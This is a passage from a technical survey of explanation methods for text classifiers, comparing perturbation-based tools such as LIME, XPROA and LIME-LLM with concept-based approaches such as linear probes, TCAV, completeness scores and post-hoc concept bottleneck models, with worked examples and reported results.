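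Fillers can also restore the meaning of the word they replace. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *LIME-LLM* that a language model may replace "terrible" with "poor". The mask then records "terrible" as absent, although most of its meaning is still in the text.

### Neighbours from a latent space

XSPELLS, described in *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars* (Lampridis, State and colleagues, 2023), generates new texts instead of masking words in the original. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one encodes a text as a vector and the other decodes a vector into a text. XSPELLS draws random vectors from the space of these vectors, called the latent space, decodes them into texts, has the classifier label the texts, and fits a decision tree. The user sees some texts with the same label as the original,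 some with a different label, and the most frequent words in each group. No word of the original is held fixed. A text decoded from a nearby vector is similar to the original only if the autoencoder places similar texts close together.

Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021) argue in *XPROAX* that random sampling explores such a large space poorly. Their method starts from the real texts closest to the original that have the opposite label. It moves in small steps between pairs of these texts to find more varied ones, then from the results with the opposite label towards the original to find where the label changes. It repeats this with the closest opposite-label texts it has found, keeps the nearest texts on each side of the boundary, and fits a linear surrogate to the words they contain. The surrogate therefore also weights words that aren't in the original.

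Those outside words can expose faults that deleting words from the original text can't. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) tested a later version, XPROA, on the restaurant review "the desserts were very bland". One of its neighbours was "the sausage were very good", which the classifier labelled negative. "Sausage" was rare in the training reviews but appeared more than four times as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, and the classifier had apparently learned to treat it as a sign of a bad review.

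However, the explanation now depends on a second network, the autoencoder, which must reproduce the original text and map similar texts to nearby vectors. When the researchers gave XPROA a variational autoencoder that did this badly, the neighbours of "stay the hell away from this book" included "where s roy with the rest?" A surrogate fitted to such texts describes how the classifier treats texts unlike the one being explained.

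The 2023 paper therefore also proposed XPROB, which uses no neural generator. It takes real texts with the opposite label and inserts words from the original where they are likely to fit, judging by word counts. Many of the results are ungrammatical, such as "this story i love". To compare the methods, Cai and colleagues used each explanation to edit texts, masking words that supported the label and repeating words that opposed it, and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. On Amazon review titles with a neural classifier, the average fall was 0.11 for XSPELLS, 0.34 for LIME, 0.57 for XPROA and 0.61 for XPROB. XPROA and XPROB had an advantage because their edits could add words that weren't in the original text, such as "hate". But XPROB did as well as XPROA with much clumsier sentences, which suggests that fluency isn't the main reason for the gain.

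XSPELLS came last in that comparison even though its decision tree matched the classifier perfectly (fidelity 1.000). A deep enough tree can separate any set of samples, so a perfect match is little evidence that the explanation is useful. The ranking also depends on who runs the test and how, since Lampridis and colleagues had reported that XSPELLS beat LIME on fidelity and usefulness and was comparable in stability.

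### Free paraphrase and controlled infilling

*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to improve on LIME and to find the edits that would most influence the classifier's decision. According to Mihaila and colleagues, who propose a competing method, LLiMe's language model paraphrases the text freely, changing its syntax, vocabulary and tone all at once and preserving at most its general meaning.

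A paraphrase of the soup review might be "We waited ages for a lukewarm bowl", which drops "cold", "nobody" and "hour" together. If every paraphrase did this, the surrogate could estimate only the joint effect of the three words and could divide it among them in any way. The paraphrase is also still a complaint about the soup and the wait, so the classifier would probably still classify it as negative, and all three words would look unimportant.

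LIME-LLM, which Mihaila and colleagues published in January 2026, returns to using masks, with one text for each mask. The language model must copy the kept words exactly and may write only in the gaps. It is told to preserve the classifier's label in half of the texts, and to push the other half towards a different label without using synonyms for important hidden words. With "cold" hidden, the first instruction might produce "The soup was bland and nobody came for an hour", and the second "The soup was superb and nobody came for an hour". The method then fits a linear surrogate to the masks, giving more weight to texts that share more words with the original and are closer to it in meaning, as measured by a separate embedding model.

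The fillers still change, and not at random. LIME-LLM tends to hide words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, so that the language model can reverse the label. These words will therefore tend to be missing from exactly the texts written to reverse the label, and their weights may partly reflect the language model's judgment of which words are important. If a classifier relies on an unexpected word, like "hour", 20 texts may not hide it often enough for the surrogate to detect its effect.

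### What LIME-LLM's scores measure

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts, 50 from each of three datasets, with BERT classifiers and 20 generated samples per text. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, HateXplain of social media posts, and CoLA of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. The classifiers had labelled all 150 texts correctly. The SST-2 texts were balanced between positive and negative, but the HateXplain texts were all hateful or offensive and the CoLA texts were all unacceptable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the fillers.

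The main measure was ROC-AUC against human rationales, which is the probability that a randomly chosen word from the rationale scores higher in the explanation than a randomly chosen word outside it. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods compared, uses the classifier's internals rather than perturbed copies of the text.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
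|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on all three datasets. Mihaila and colleagues call this score explanation fidelity, but it measures agreement with human rationales, which is plausibility. The measure also favours methods that use a large language model, because such a model can predict well which words people would mark. Mihaila and colleagues refined their prompts on training examples with marked rationales, which Claude had generated for SST-2 and CoLA. The origin of the test rationales for these two datasets isn't entirely clear. The main text describes them as human annotations, but an appendix says that a language model produced them and two people verified them.

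LIME's scores of 0.336 and 0.255 are suspicious because they are far below chance, which is about 0.5. To get 0.255, LIME has to rank the rationale words near the bottom fairly consistently. Mihaila and colleagues blame broken text and argue that deletion gives no signal on CoLA, but an explanation with no signal would rank words at random and score close to chance.

One possible cause is a reversed sign. If the test ranked words by their weight towards "acceptable" when the classifier had predicted "unacceptable", the words that caused the error would come last. The scores fit this guess. LIME scored far below 0.5 on the two samples with only unwanted classes, and 0.510 on the balanced SST-2 sample, where a fixed sign would be right for one half and wrong for the other. Reversing the rankings would give LIME 0.664 on HateXplain and 0.745 on CoLA, both above LIME-LLM. The paper neither confirms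 nor rules out a reversed sign, so its figures are weak evidence that LIME is worse.

LLiMe's scores also need to be read with caution. It produced no valid explanation for 86 per cent of the 50 HateXplain posts (all but about seven), probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

A second measure, PR-AUC, depends more on whether the highest-ranked words are in the rationale. On this measure, LIME-LLM scored highest only on CoLA. On SST-2 it scored 0.425, behind Integrated Gradients (0.483) and Partition SHAP (0.455), which needs no language model.

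The choice of language model also matters. With GPT-4.1 in place of Claude, LIME-LLM's ROC-AUC fell to 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, both below Integrated Gradients. With Gemini 3 Flash, it was 0.682 and 0.659. The classifier was the same each time, so these differences come from the explanation tool.

### Unstable explanations

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same text can give different weights. Mihaila and colleagues repeated LIME with 30 random seeds and found 95 per cent confidence intervals of at most ±0.003 around its average ROC-AUC. The average over 50 texts is therefore stable, but the explanations of single texts could still vary a lot. Running the classifier on every possible mask would remove this randomness, but is feasible only for short texts.

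Explanations can also change with the classifier's random seed. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers, and compared KernelSHAP's explanations of texts to which both gave the same label. They took the highest-scoring quarter of tokens in each explanation and divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, this overlap ranged from 50 to 75 per cent and averaged 65. An overlap of 65 per cent means that the two lists share about four-fifths of their tokens. Some of the disagreement may be correct, since two networks can use different words to reach the same label, but people given these explanations would still see different reasons for the same decision.

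Small changes in wording have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues put each of 200 adjective-noun pairs into five short templates, such as "delicious soup", "the soup is delicious" and "this is a very delicious soup". The classifier's predictions barely changed across the five versions of each pair. LIME's weight for the adjective averaged 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.11. For the noun, it averaged 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.06, which is larger than the average weight. The variation is partly due to the texts being so short, since "delicious soup" has only four masks.

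Realistic neighbours didn't reliably make explanations more consistent. Cai and colleagues also measured the similarity between the explanations in each set, where 1 means that the two words kept the same relative weights. XPROB scored 0.89 and LIME 0.82, but XPROA, which generates the more natural sentences, scored 0.78. Its neighbourhoods are more varied and include many new words, which can take weight from the original ones.

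Several variants of LIME aim to reduce the variation in its explanations. DLIME replaces random sampling with a deterministic neighbourhood, S-LIME uses hypothesis tests, BayLIME fits a Bayesian surrogate, and GLIME and OptiLIME revise the sampling or the weighting. A deterministic method can still give the same wrong explanation every time. Mihaila and colleagues object that these variants typically still mask words and so still produce broken text.

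### What an explanation costs

LIME doesn't use a generator, and its default 5,000 classifier calls take little time if the classifier is small. In Cai and colleagues' tests with a small neural classifier on restaurant reviews, LIME took 0.02 seconds per explanation, XPROB 0.8, XPROA 4.3 and XSPELLS 14.4. The gap should narrow for larger classifiers, because each of LIME's calls takes longer.

To explain one text, LIME-LLM needs the classifier's output for only 20 generated texts, and one call to the language model produces all of them. The 150 test texts took 150 generation calls and 58 minutes, or about 23 seconds per text. LLiMe made 3,550 generation calls in 11 hours, or about 24 calls and four and a half minutes per text.

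PLEX avoids perturbation when it produces an explanation. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, train a small network $\phi$ that takes the classifier's hidden representation $h$ and the final vector $h_w$ of a word. The word's score is the cosine similarity of the two outputs:

$$s_w = \frac{\phi(h)\cdot\phi(h_w)}{\lVert\phi(h)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(h_w)\rVert}$$

During training, $\phi$ learns to reproduce the scores that LIME or SHAP gave to the words of 400 sentences per label. Perturbation therefore still happens, but only once per classifier. Computing the training scores took about one hour with LIME or three with SHAP, and training took about six more hours. PLEX also needs the classifier's hidden vectors.

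After that, PLEX explained a short sentence in 0.52 seconds, whereas LIME and SHAP took 5.67 seconds with only 256 perturbed copies. At these speeds, PLEX makes up for the seven hours of preparation with LIME after roughly 4,900 explanations. For long sentences and the largest classifier, PLEX needed about 3,600 times fewer arithmetic operations than the older methods with 4,096 copies. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) also trains an explainer once, but uses it to explain the outputs of language models.

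*PLEX* claims more than 92 per cent agreement with LIME and SHAP in its abstract, but its detailed results for emotion classification are lower. PLEX and LIME ranked the same word first nearly 80 per cent of the time, and their top three words overlapped by about half. Closer agreement wouldn't show that the explanations are right, because PLEX learns from scores based on deletion and would reproduce any errors that broken texts cause in those scores.

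## Mapping hidden representations onto named attributes

To build an attribute explanation, a developer runs the classifier on ordinary reviews without deleting any words. The developer saves the hidden representation $h$ of each review and uses labelled examples to find which patterns in $h$ go with complaints about food, service or price. The classifier's weights stay frozen, but the attribute mapping is a second model, and its mistakes end up in the explanation.

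### From hidden vectors to attribute scores

The developer first chooses the attributes. People can list a dozen in a few minutes, but they tend to list the ones they already suspect matter. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that the examples people supply for an attribute may encode confirmation bias.

The developer then needs texts labelled for each attribute. Experts can label reviews like those the classifier handles, but this is slow and expensive. An existing dataset, such as hotel reviews labelled for slow service, is cheaper but comes from a different domain. A language model can also do the labelling. *Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) mentions two systems that use this method. Text Bottleneck Models take their attribute labels from GPT-4, and C3M combines labels from ChatGPT with labels from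 people.

For each attribute $k$, the developer fits a linear probe, which adds up the numbers in $h$ with a weight for each and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

$$a_k(x) = \sigma\big(v_k\cdot h(x) + c_k\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The vector $v_k$ holds the weights and $c_k$ is a constant. The developer chooses them to minimize the logistic loss, where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if text $i$ has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't:

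$$-\sum_i \Big[y_{ik}\log a_k(x_i) + (1-y_{ik})\log\big(1-a_k(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

A probe on base-size BERT has 769 parameters, so with only 300 labelled training reviews it can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Therefore, only its accuracy on reviews held out from training is evidence that $h$ contains the attribute.

A linear probe can detect an attribute only if the classifier already represents it along a single direction in the space of hidden vectors. A larger network could replace the probe, but it might itself compute the attribute from whatever information about the words remains in $h$.

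### From attribute scores to the classifier's output

The attribute surrogate predicts the classifier's output from the attribute scores. For two labels it can take the form

$$g(x) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k\, a_k(x)\Big)$$

The developer chooses the $\beta$s to minimize $\sum_i (f(x_i)-g(x_i))^2$, where $f(x)$ is the classifier's probability of "negative". Fitting $g$ to the correct labels instead could give quite a different model. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate matched the network well, with an $R^2$ of 0.92, but it predicted the real costs worse than a linear model fitted directly to them (0.67 against 0.78).

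The developer then checks the surrogate's fidelity on held-out texts, using $R^2$ for the probabilities or the share of matching labels.

Suppose the soup review has two attributes, poor food and slow service, each scored 0 or 1. The classifier's probabilities below are the invented ones for the four versions of the review, one for each combination of keeping or removing "nobody" and "hour". The surrogate has an intercept of −1.39 and weights of 1.39 for poor food and 2.48 for slow service.

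| Poor food | Slow service | Classifier | Attribute surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

According to these weights, poor food multiplies the odds of "negative" by about 4 ($e^{1.39}$) and slow service multiplies them by about 12 ($e^{2.48}$). A linear model over words had to split the effect of "nobody came for an hour" between "nobody" and "hour". The attribute surrogate avoids this because the probe treats the phrase as one complaint before the surrogate adds the weights. But the surrogate can still miss interactions between attributes. In the last row, it gives 0.92 while the classifier gives 0.95, because the two complaints together affect the classifier slightly more than the sum of their weights predicts.

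Now suppose the probe gives slow service a score of 0.3 instead of 1, perhaps because most of its training examples contained the word "slow". The surrogate's output becomes $\sigma(-1.39+1.39+0.3\times 2.48) \approx 0.68$, while the classifier still returns 0.95. In the surrogate, slow service now contributes 0.74 and poor food 1.39, so the user would conclude that the food was the main problem. But in the classifier, removing the complaint about the wait lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.50, while removing the one about the soup lowers it only to 0.75.

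A developer would probably notice a gap between 0.68 and 0.95, but a consistent error is harder to find. If the probe gave 0.3 to every review with slow service and 0 to the rest, refitting the surrogate would raise the weight from 2.48 to about 8.27 and restore the outputs in the table. The surrogate can therefore have high fidelity even when the probe's scores are inaccurate.

### How much the attributes leave out

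Fidelity depends on the particular surrogate. Yeh and colleagues wanted a measure of the attributes themselves, and asked how accurate the classifier could remain if its later layers received only what the attribute scores contain. They called this completeness:

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_q \Pr\big[y = \hat y\big(q(a(x))\big)\big] - r}{\Pr\big[y=\hat y\big(h(x)\big)\big] - r}$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\hat y(\cdot)$ is the label that the classifier's remaining layers assign to a hidden vector, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The function $q$ turns attribute scores back into a hidden vector, and $\sup_q$ means the best result that any choice of $q$ can achieve. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small network to serve as $q$. If the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time with the original hidden vectors and 82 per cent of the time with those rebuilt from attribute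 scores, and guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, then completeness is $(0.82 - 0.50)/(0.90 - 0.50) = 0.8$.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that if the completeness score is too low, users can label further attributes that might matter to the model. A high score is harder to interpret. Yeh and colleagues tested a network that classified 90 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly. Their method found four attributes without labels, and these had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of nearly 89 per cent. But "worst" and "awful" were among the most common words in the passages closest to one attribute, as were "excellent" and "wonderful" in those closest to another. Such attributes nearly restate the label, so they can explain little even when their completeness is high.

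Completeness also uses the correct labels, so it doesn't measure fidelity. Bidusa and Markovitch point out that two models, each 90 per cent accurate, can disagree on 20 per cent of texts if their mistakes don't overlap.

An attribute can be useless by itself but essential in combination with another. For example, a classifier might label a review "mixed" if exactly one of the food and the service was good. If each is good in half of all reviews, independently of the other, knowing only about the food doesn't help predict the label, so that attribute's completeness is 0. Together, the two attributes have a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues give a general version of this example and divide the credit among attributes with Shapley values, using completeness as the payoff. They call the resulting score ConceptSHAP, and it would be 0.5 for each attribute here.

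### Concept activation vectors

A developer can also test a single attribute without fitting a surrogate. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which trains a linear classifier to separate the hidden vectors of examples of the attribute from those of random examples. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the attribute. A linear probe's weights, scaled to length one, give the same kind of vector.

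TCAV then measures how the score for a label changes if the hidden vector moves a very small distance along $v$. For label $k$, with score $z_k$, this is the directional derivative

$$S_k(x) = \nabla z_k\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of texts in class $k$ for which $S_k(x)$ is positive. If moving towards "slow service" raises the classifier's score for "negative" in 80 of 100 negative reviews, the TCAV score is 0.8. It describes a whole class of texts, and the sizes of the derivatives don't affect it.

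In the classifier from the first section, the label scores are $z = Wh+b$. The gradient of $z_k$ with respect to $h$ is the same row of $W$ for every text, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The developer can get a score between 0 and 1 only by using an earlier layer, with at least one non-linear step after it.

Any set of examples, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random examples, and accept an attribute only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This screens out meaningless vectors, but a vector that passes may still represent something other than the attribute it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. The vector apparently reflected suits or ties in the example pictures.

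Yeh and colleagues object that TCAV assumes a first-order relationship between attribute and output. In the "mixed" example, more evidence of good service raises the model's score for "mixed" if the food was bad and lowers it if the food was good. The TCAV score would therefore be about 0.5, so the test would reject the attribute even though the label depends on it completely. They also note that ten attributes with high TCAV scores may still be far from a complete explanation.

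Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, applied TCAV to text classifiers based on RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT. They averaged the hidden vectors of the example texts instead of training a linear classifier. They wanted to know why classifiers trained on abuse written before COVID-19 struggled with pandemic-era racism against Asians. They labelled the abusive posts in two test sets and found that 85 per cent in one set were explicit (containing insults or profanity, for instance), compared with 8 per cent in the other. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments had an F1 score of 0.69 on the mostly explicit set and 0.27 on the mostly implicit one.

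Nejadgholi and colleagues say the classifiers' sensitivities to explicit and implicit abuse could explain this gap. They also adapted the method to score how explicit a single post is, and used the scores to choose new training examples. This gave higher accuracy with fewer examples than the usual strategy of choosing the posts the classifier is least confident about.

A second study, *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023), examined whether three abuse classifiers over-rely on negative emotion, treating any such emotion about a protected group as abuse. "You have to stop calling [them] disgusting", for example, expresses negative emotion but isn't hateful. The researchers tested each classifier on 140 hateful and 140 non-hateful sentences and averaged its error rate over every possible cut-off. The average was 0.40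 for Jigsaw, 0.41 for Civil Comments and 0.50 for TweetEval. TweetEval therefore did no better on these sentences than a classifier that gave both sets identical scores, which would also get 0.50.

The aim was to find such faults without a special test set. Nejadgholi and colleagues generated examples of the attribute from short templates, and added a measure that averages the positive derivatives, counting the rest as zero, so that their size matters:

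$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{mag} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X,\; S(x)>0} S(x)$$

Nejadgholi and colleagues report that the TCAV measures lead to conclusions similar to those from the test sentences. But with three classifiers, two of them nearly tied, a random choice would identify the worst one a third of the time. The size of a derivative also depends on the scale of a classifier's hidden vectors and label scores, so comparing raw values across classifiers is risky. They compare the values with those for random examples partly for this reason.

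### Attributes that a probe can find but the classifier ignores

A network's hidden vectors can contain information that its output doesn't depend on. Suppose $h$ has two numbers, the first recording complaints about food and the second complaints about price, and the score for "negative" exceeds the score for "positive" by $s = 2h_1$. A probe can predict price complaints perfectly from $h_2$, but changing $h_2$ never changes the label. The probe's accuracy therefore shows only that $h$ contains the information, not that the classifier uses it.

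The surrogate can make this worse when the developer's list omits an attribute that the classifier uses. If the classifier uses food but the list includes only price, and people who complain about one often complain about the other, the surrogate will give price a positive weight. Fidelity may be quite good, but the explanation will name an attribute that the classifier doesn't use.

Erasure tests whether the classifier uses the information. The developer removes the component of $h$ that lies along the attribute's direction $v$ (of length one) and runs the rest of the classifier on what remains:

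$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

If $s = w\cdot h + \text{constant}$, erasure lowers $s$ by $(w\cdot v)(v\cdot h)$. The first factor is the directional derivative that TCAV uses, here for the difference between the two label scores. The second is how much of the attribute this text contains. Multiplying them converts the score's sensitivity to the attribute into the attribute's effect on this prediction. In the example, the price direction is $(0,1)$ and $w$ is $(2,0)$, so $w\cdot v = 0$ and erasing price correctly leaves $s$ unchanged.

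Erasure can mislead if the probe learns the wrong direction. If price and food complaints often appear together in the probe's training texts, the probe might learn $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead of $(0,1)$. For a review with $h=(1,1)$, erasing this direction leaves $h'=(0.16,-0.12)$. The difference $s$ falls from 2 to 0.32, and the probability of "negative" falls from 0.88 to 0.58. The classifier would seem to rely heavily on price, even though the drop came from removing most of the food component.

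Erasure can also remove too little. The attribute may be present along several directions, so a new probe trained on the erased vectors may still predict it. The developer can keep erasing until no linear probe beats chance, but each round removes more of the other information and produces hidden vectors that no real text would give. The output may then change because the vectors are unrealistic, as it does when a sentence is missing half its words.

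### Attributes when only the outputs are available

A developer without access to $h$ can have people or a language model label each text's attributes, send the texts to the classifier, and fit the same surrogate with these labels in place of the probe's scores. The explanation looks the same, for example "poor food, slow service" with a weight for each, but the labels describe the text, whether or not the classifier represents those attributes.

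The court-case classifier in the first section, for example, received only the first and last 256 tokens of a long document. A language model that read the whole document might label an attribute based on a passage in the middle, which the classifier never processed. A probe can't introduce this error because its input is the classifier's own representation.

A probe may also pick up the classifier's faults. The invented classifier described earlier treats "hour" as a near-certain sign of a bad review. A probe for slow service, fitted to its hidden vectors, might rely on the same signal and give a high score to "The soup was superb and we happily stayed for an hour". A person would see that the score was wrong, which would be a clue to the classifier's fault. A careful annotator would correctly label the review as having no slow service, and the surrogate would then probably predict "positive"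 where the classifier returned "negative". That disagreement is also a clue, but the developer would see it only if their texts included reviews of long, happy meals.

If the attribute and the output each have two values, a short formula gives the best accuracy with which anyone could guess the classifier's label from the attribute. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives it from the main term of Yeh and colleagues' completeness score. With the classifier's label $\hat f(x)$ and the attribute $c(x)$ both coded as $-1$ or $+1$, it is

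$$\frac12+\frac12\sum_{\ell=\pm1}\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(x)\mid c(x)=\ell\big]\Big|\cdot\Pr\big(c(x)=\ell\big)$$

Suppose 40 per cent of reviews complain about slow service, and the classifier calls 90 per cent of these and 30 per cent of the others negative. The two averages have sizes 0.8 and 0.4, so the result is $0.5+0.5\,(0.8\times0.4+0.4\times0.6)=0.78$. Calculating this doesn't require training $q$ or looking inside the network. But the result measures association, so slow service could score 0.78 just because it tends to occur alongside whatever the classifier actually responds to.

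### Random directions can do as well as named ones

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps the network frozen up to $h$, computes attribute scores from $h$, and trains a new final layer to predict the correct labels from the scores. The new layer replaces the old one, so the scores determine the output. Researchers usually judge such models by their accuracy. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that high accuracy is very weak evidence that the scores measure the attributes they are named after.

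Suppose the hidden representation $h$ has two numbers, the classifier uses only $h_1$, and a developer picks two arbitrary scores, $a_1 = h_1+2h_2$ and $a_2 = 3h_1-h_2$. Then $h_1 = (a_1+2a_2)/7$, so a final layer that weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the ratio 1 to 2 recovers exactly what the classifier used. If the developer called $a_1$ "poor food" and $a_2$ "slow service", the model would be as accurate as the original, but its explanations would be meaningless.

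The general argument assumes that the hidden vectors, which have $d$ numbers each, all lie in a flat subspace of only $m$ dimensions. Then $h = Uz$, where $z$ has $m$ numbers and the columns of $U$ span the subspace. Let $P$ be a matrix of random numbers that computes $K$ scores, $a = Ph = PUz$, with $K$ at least $m$. The columns of $PU$ are then linearly independent with probability one, so the pseudo-inverse $(PU)^{\dagger}$ recovers $z$ from $a$, and

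$$h = U(PU)^{\dagger}a, \qquad Wh+b = \big[\,WU(PU)^{\dagger}\,\big]\,a + b$$

The expression in brackets is another matrix of weights, so a linear final layer can reproduce the original outputs exactly from random scores. If BERT's 768-number vectors occupied only 60 dimensions, 60 random scores would be enough.

Real hidden vectors more plausibly lie near a curved surface. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about how well random projections preserve distances. The number of random scores needed grows linearly with the surface's dimension $m$ but only logarithmically with $d$. Recovering the information may then require a non-linear final layer.

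Their experiments support this. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with named attributes did only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions. Results were similar on two other sets of photographs and a set of synthetic images. Leakage partly explains this, since the final layer can use information in the scores that is unrelated to the attributes' names.

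The same algebra applies to attribute surrogates. A surrogate that is linear in enough random scores can match the classifier's label scores exactly, giving it perfect fidelity. The attributes' completeness would also be 1, or nearly 1, because Yeh and colleagues lose some information by setting small scores to zero. This is unlikely to happen by chance with two attributes and 768 dimensions, but it becomes a serious possibility with 100 attributes. Fitting another surrogate to the same number of random directions is a useful way to check how much fidelity the named ones add.

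### Borrowed examples and mistaken annotators

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a mapping faithful if it minimizes the expected error between its scores and the true attributes on the inputs of the actual task. This definition is narrower than faithfulness to the classifier's reasoning, since it concerns only whether the attribute names fit the scores. They identify two training methods that can prevent a mapping from being faithful in this sense.

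One is to use examples from a different domain. A result from the theory of domain adaptation limits how much worse the mapping can become:

$$J_{task} \le J_{aux} + \tfrac12\,\hat d + \Omega + \lambda, \qquad \hat d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$$

$J_{task}$ is the mapping's average absolute error on the task, and $J_{aux}$ is its error on the auxiliary data. $\Omega$ allows for the limited number of samples, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single mapping for both domains. To estimate the divergence $\hat d$, the developer trains a simple classifier to predict which domain a hidden vector comes from, and $\epsilon$ is its error rate. If the classifier does no better than chance, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $\hat d$ is 0.

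The bound is a weak guarantee. If the simple classifier tells hotel reviews from restaurant reviews with an error of 10 per cent, $\hat d$ is 1.6, and the mapping's average error could be 0.8 higher on restaurants than on hotels, when the maximum possible error is 1. The estimate $\hat d$ is more useful for comparing candidate datasets. On the synthetic images, its correlation with the actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9, and computing it requires no attribute labels for the task.

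The argument relies on $\lambda$ being negligible, so an attribute must keep its meaning across domains. Text can easily violate this condition. For example, "They took an hour" describes slow service in a restaurant but fast service in a repair shop.

The other problem comes from annotators that make systematic mistakes. Let $\tilde y_k$ be the annotator's label and $y_k$ the true one. When a linear mapping has fully fitted the annotator's labels, the average of $(a_k-\tilde y_k)h_j$ is zero for every number $h_j$ in the hidden vector. For the mapping to be optimal for the true labels too, the average of $(a_k-y_k)h_j$ must also be zero. Subtracting one from the other leaves the condition

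$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde y_k(x)-y_k(x))\,h_j(x)\big]=0 \quad\text{for every } k \text{ and } j$$

The annotator can therefore make mistakes, as long as they don't correlate with anything in $h$. A language model that marked slow service whenever a text mentioned a length of time would fail this condition, because $h$ almost certainly encodes such mentions and the probe would learn to detect them.

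Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that random labeling mistakes cancel out. This holds for the boundary between "present" and "absent" but not quite for the scores. Randomly flipping a quarter of the labels lowers the average label of texts that have the attribute from 1 to 0.75 and raises that of the others from 0 to 0.25. A cut-off of one half still separates the two groups, but an attribute surrogate that uses the scores would have to compensate for this narrower range.

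The experiments used synthetic images in 36 classes, each showing a single object with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. They compared a trained final layer with a fixed rule that would always be right if the attribute scores were correct. Three vision models, CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO, served as annotators.

| How the mapping learned | Attribute accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
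|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Labels with 25 per cent random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP's labels | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3's labels | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO's labels | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained layer was almost perfect in every row, regardless of what the scores meant. The fixed rule showed which mappings were bad, and with Grounding DINO's labels it performed only slightly better than chance (0.028).

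Schmalwasser and colleagues propose two measures for choosing an annotator, the accuracy of its labels and the correlation between its errors and the hidden numbers. Their results give reason for caution about the correlation. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so it would be preferred by that measure, yet it did by far the worst under the fixed rule. Its high attribute accuracy is also misleading. It often failed to detect attributes that were present, but most attributes are absent from any one image, so a mapping that nearly always returns "absent" is usually right. Both measures also require true attribute labels for at least a sample, which a developer who turns to an automatic annotator may not have.

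All of these experiments use images. The algebra doesn't depend on the kind of input, but only experiments on text can show how many random scores a text classifier would need and how systematic a language model's labelling errors are. A direct equivalent for text would replace a classifier's attribute directions with random ones and compare the results. Bidusa and Markovitch's experiments come close to this, although they had a different purpose.

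### Inserting attributes into an existing language model

A Concept Layer sits between two layers of a finished language model. It converts the hidden vector into attribute scores and the scores back into a hidden vector, which then continues through the model. Bidusa and Markovitch don't need labelled examples to build it. They run each attribute's name or description through the model's first layers and scale the resulting vector to length one. With these vectors as the rows of a matrix $M$, the layer computes

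$$h' = M^{\dagger} M h$$

The user sees the cosine similarity between the text and each attribute, which is the matching entry of $Mh$ divided by the length of $h$.

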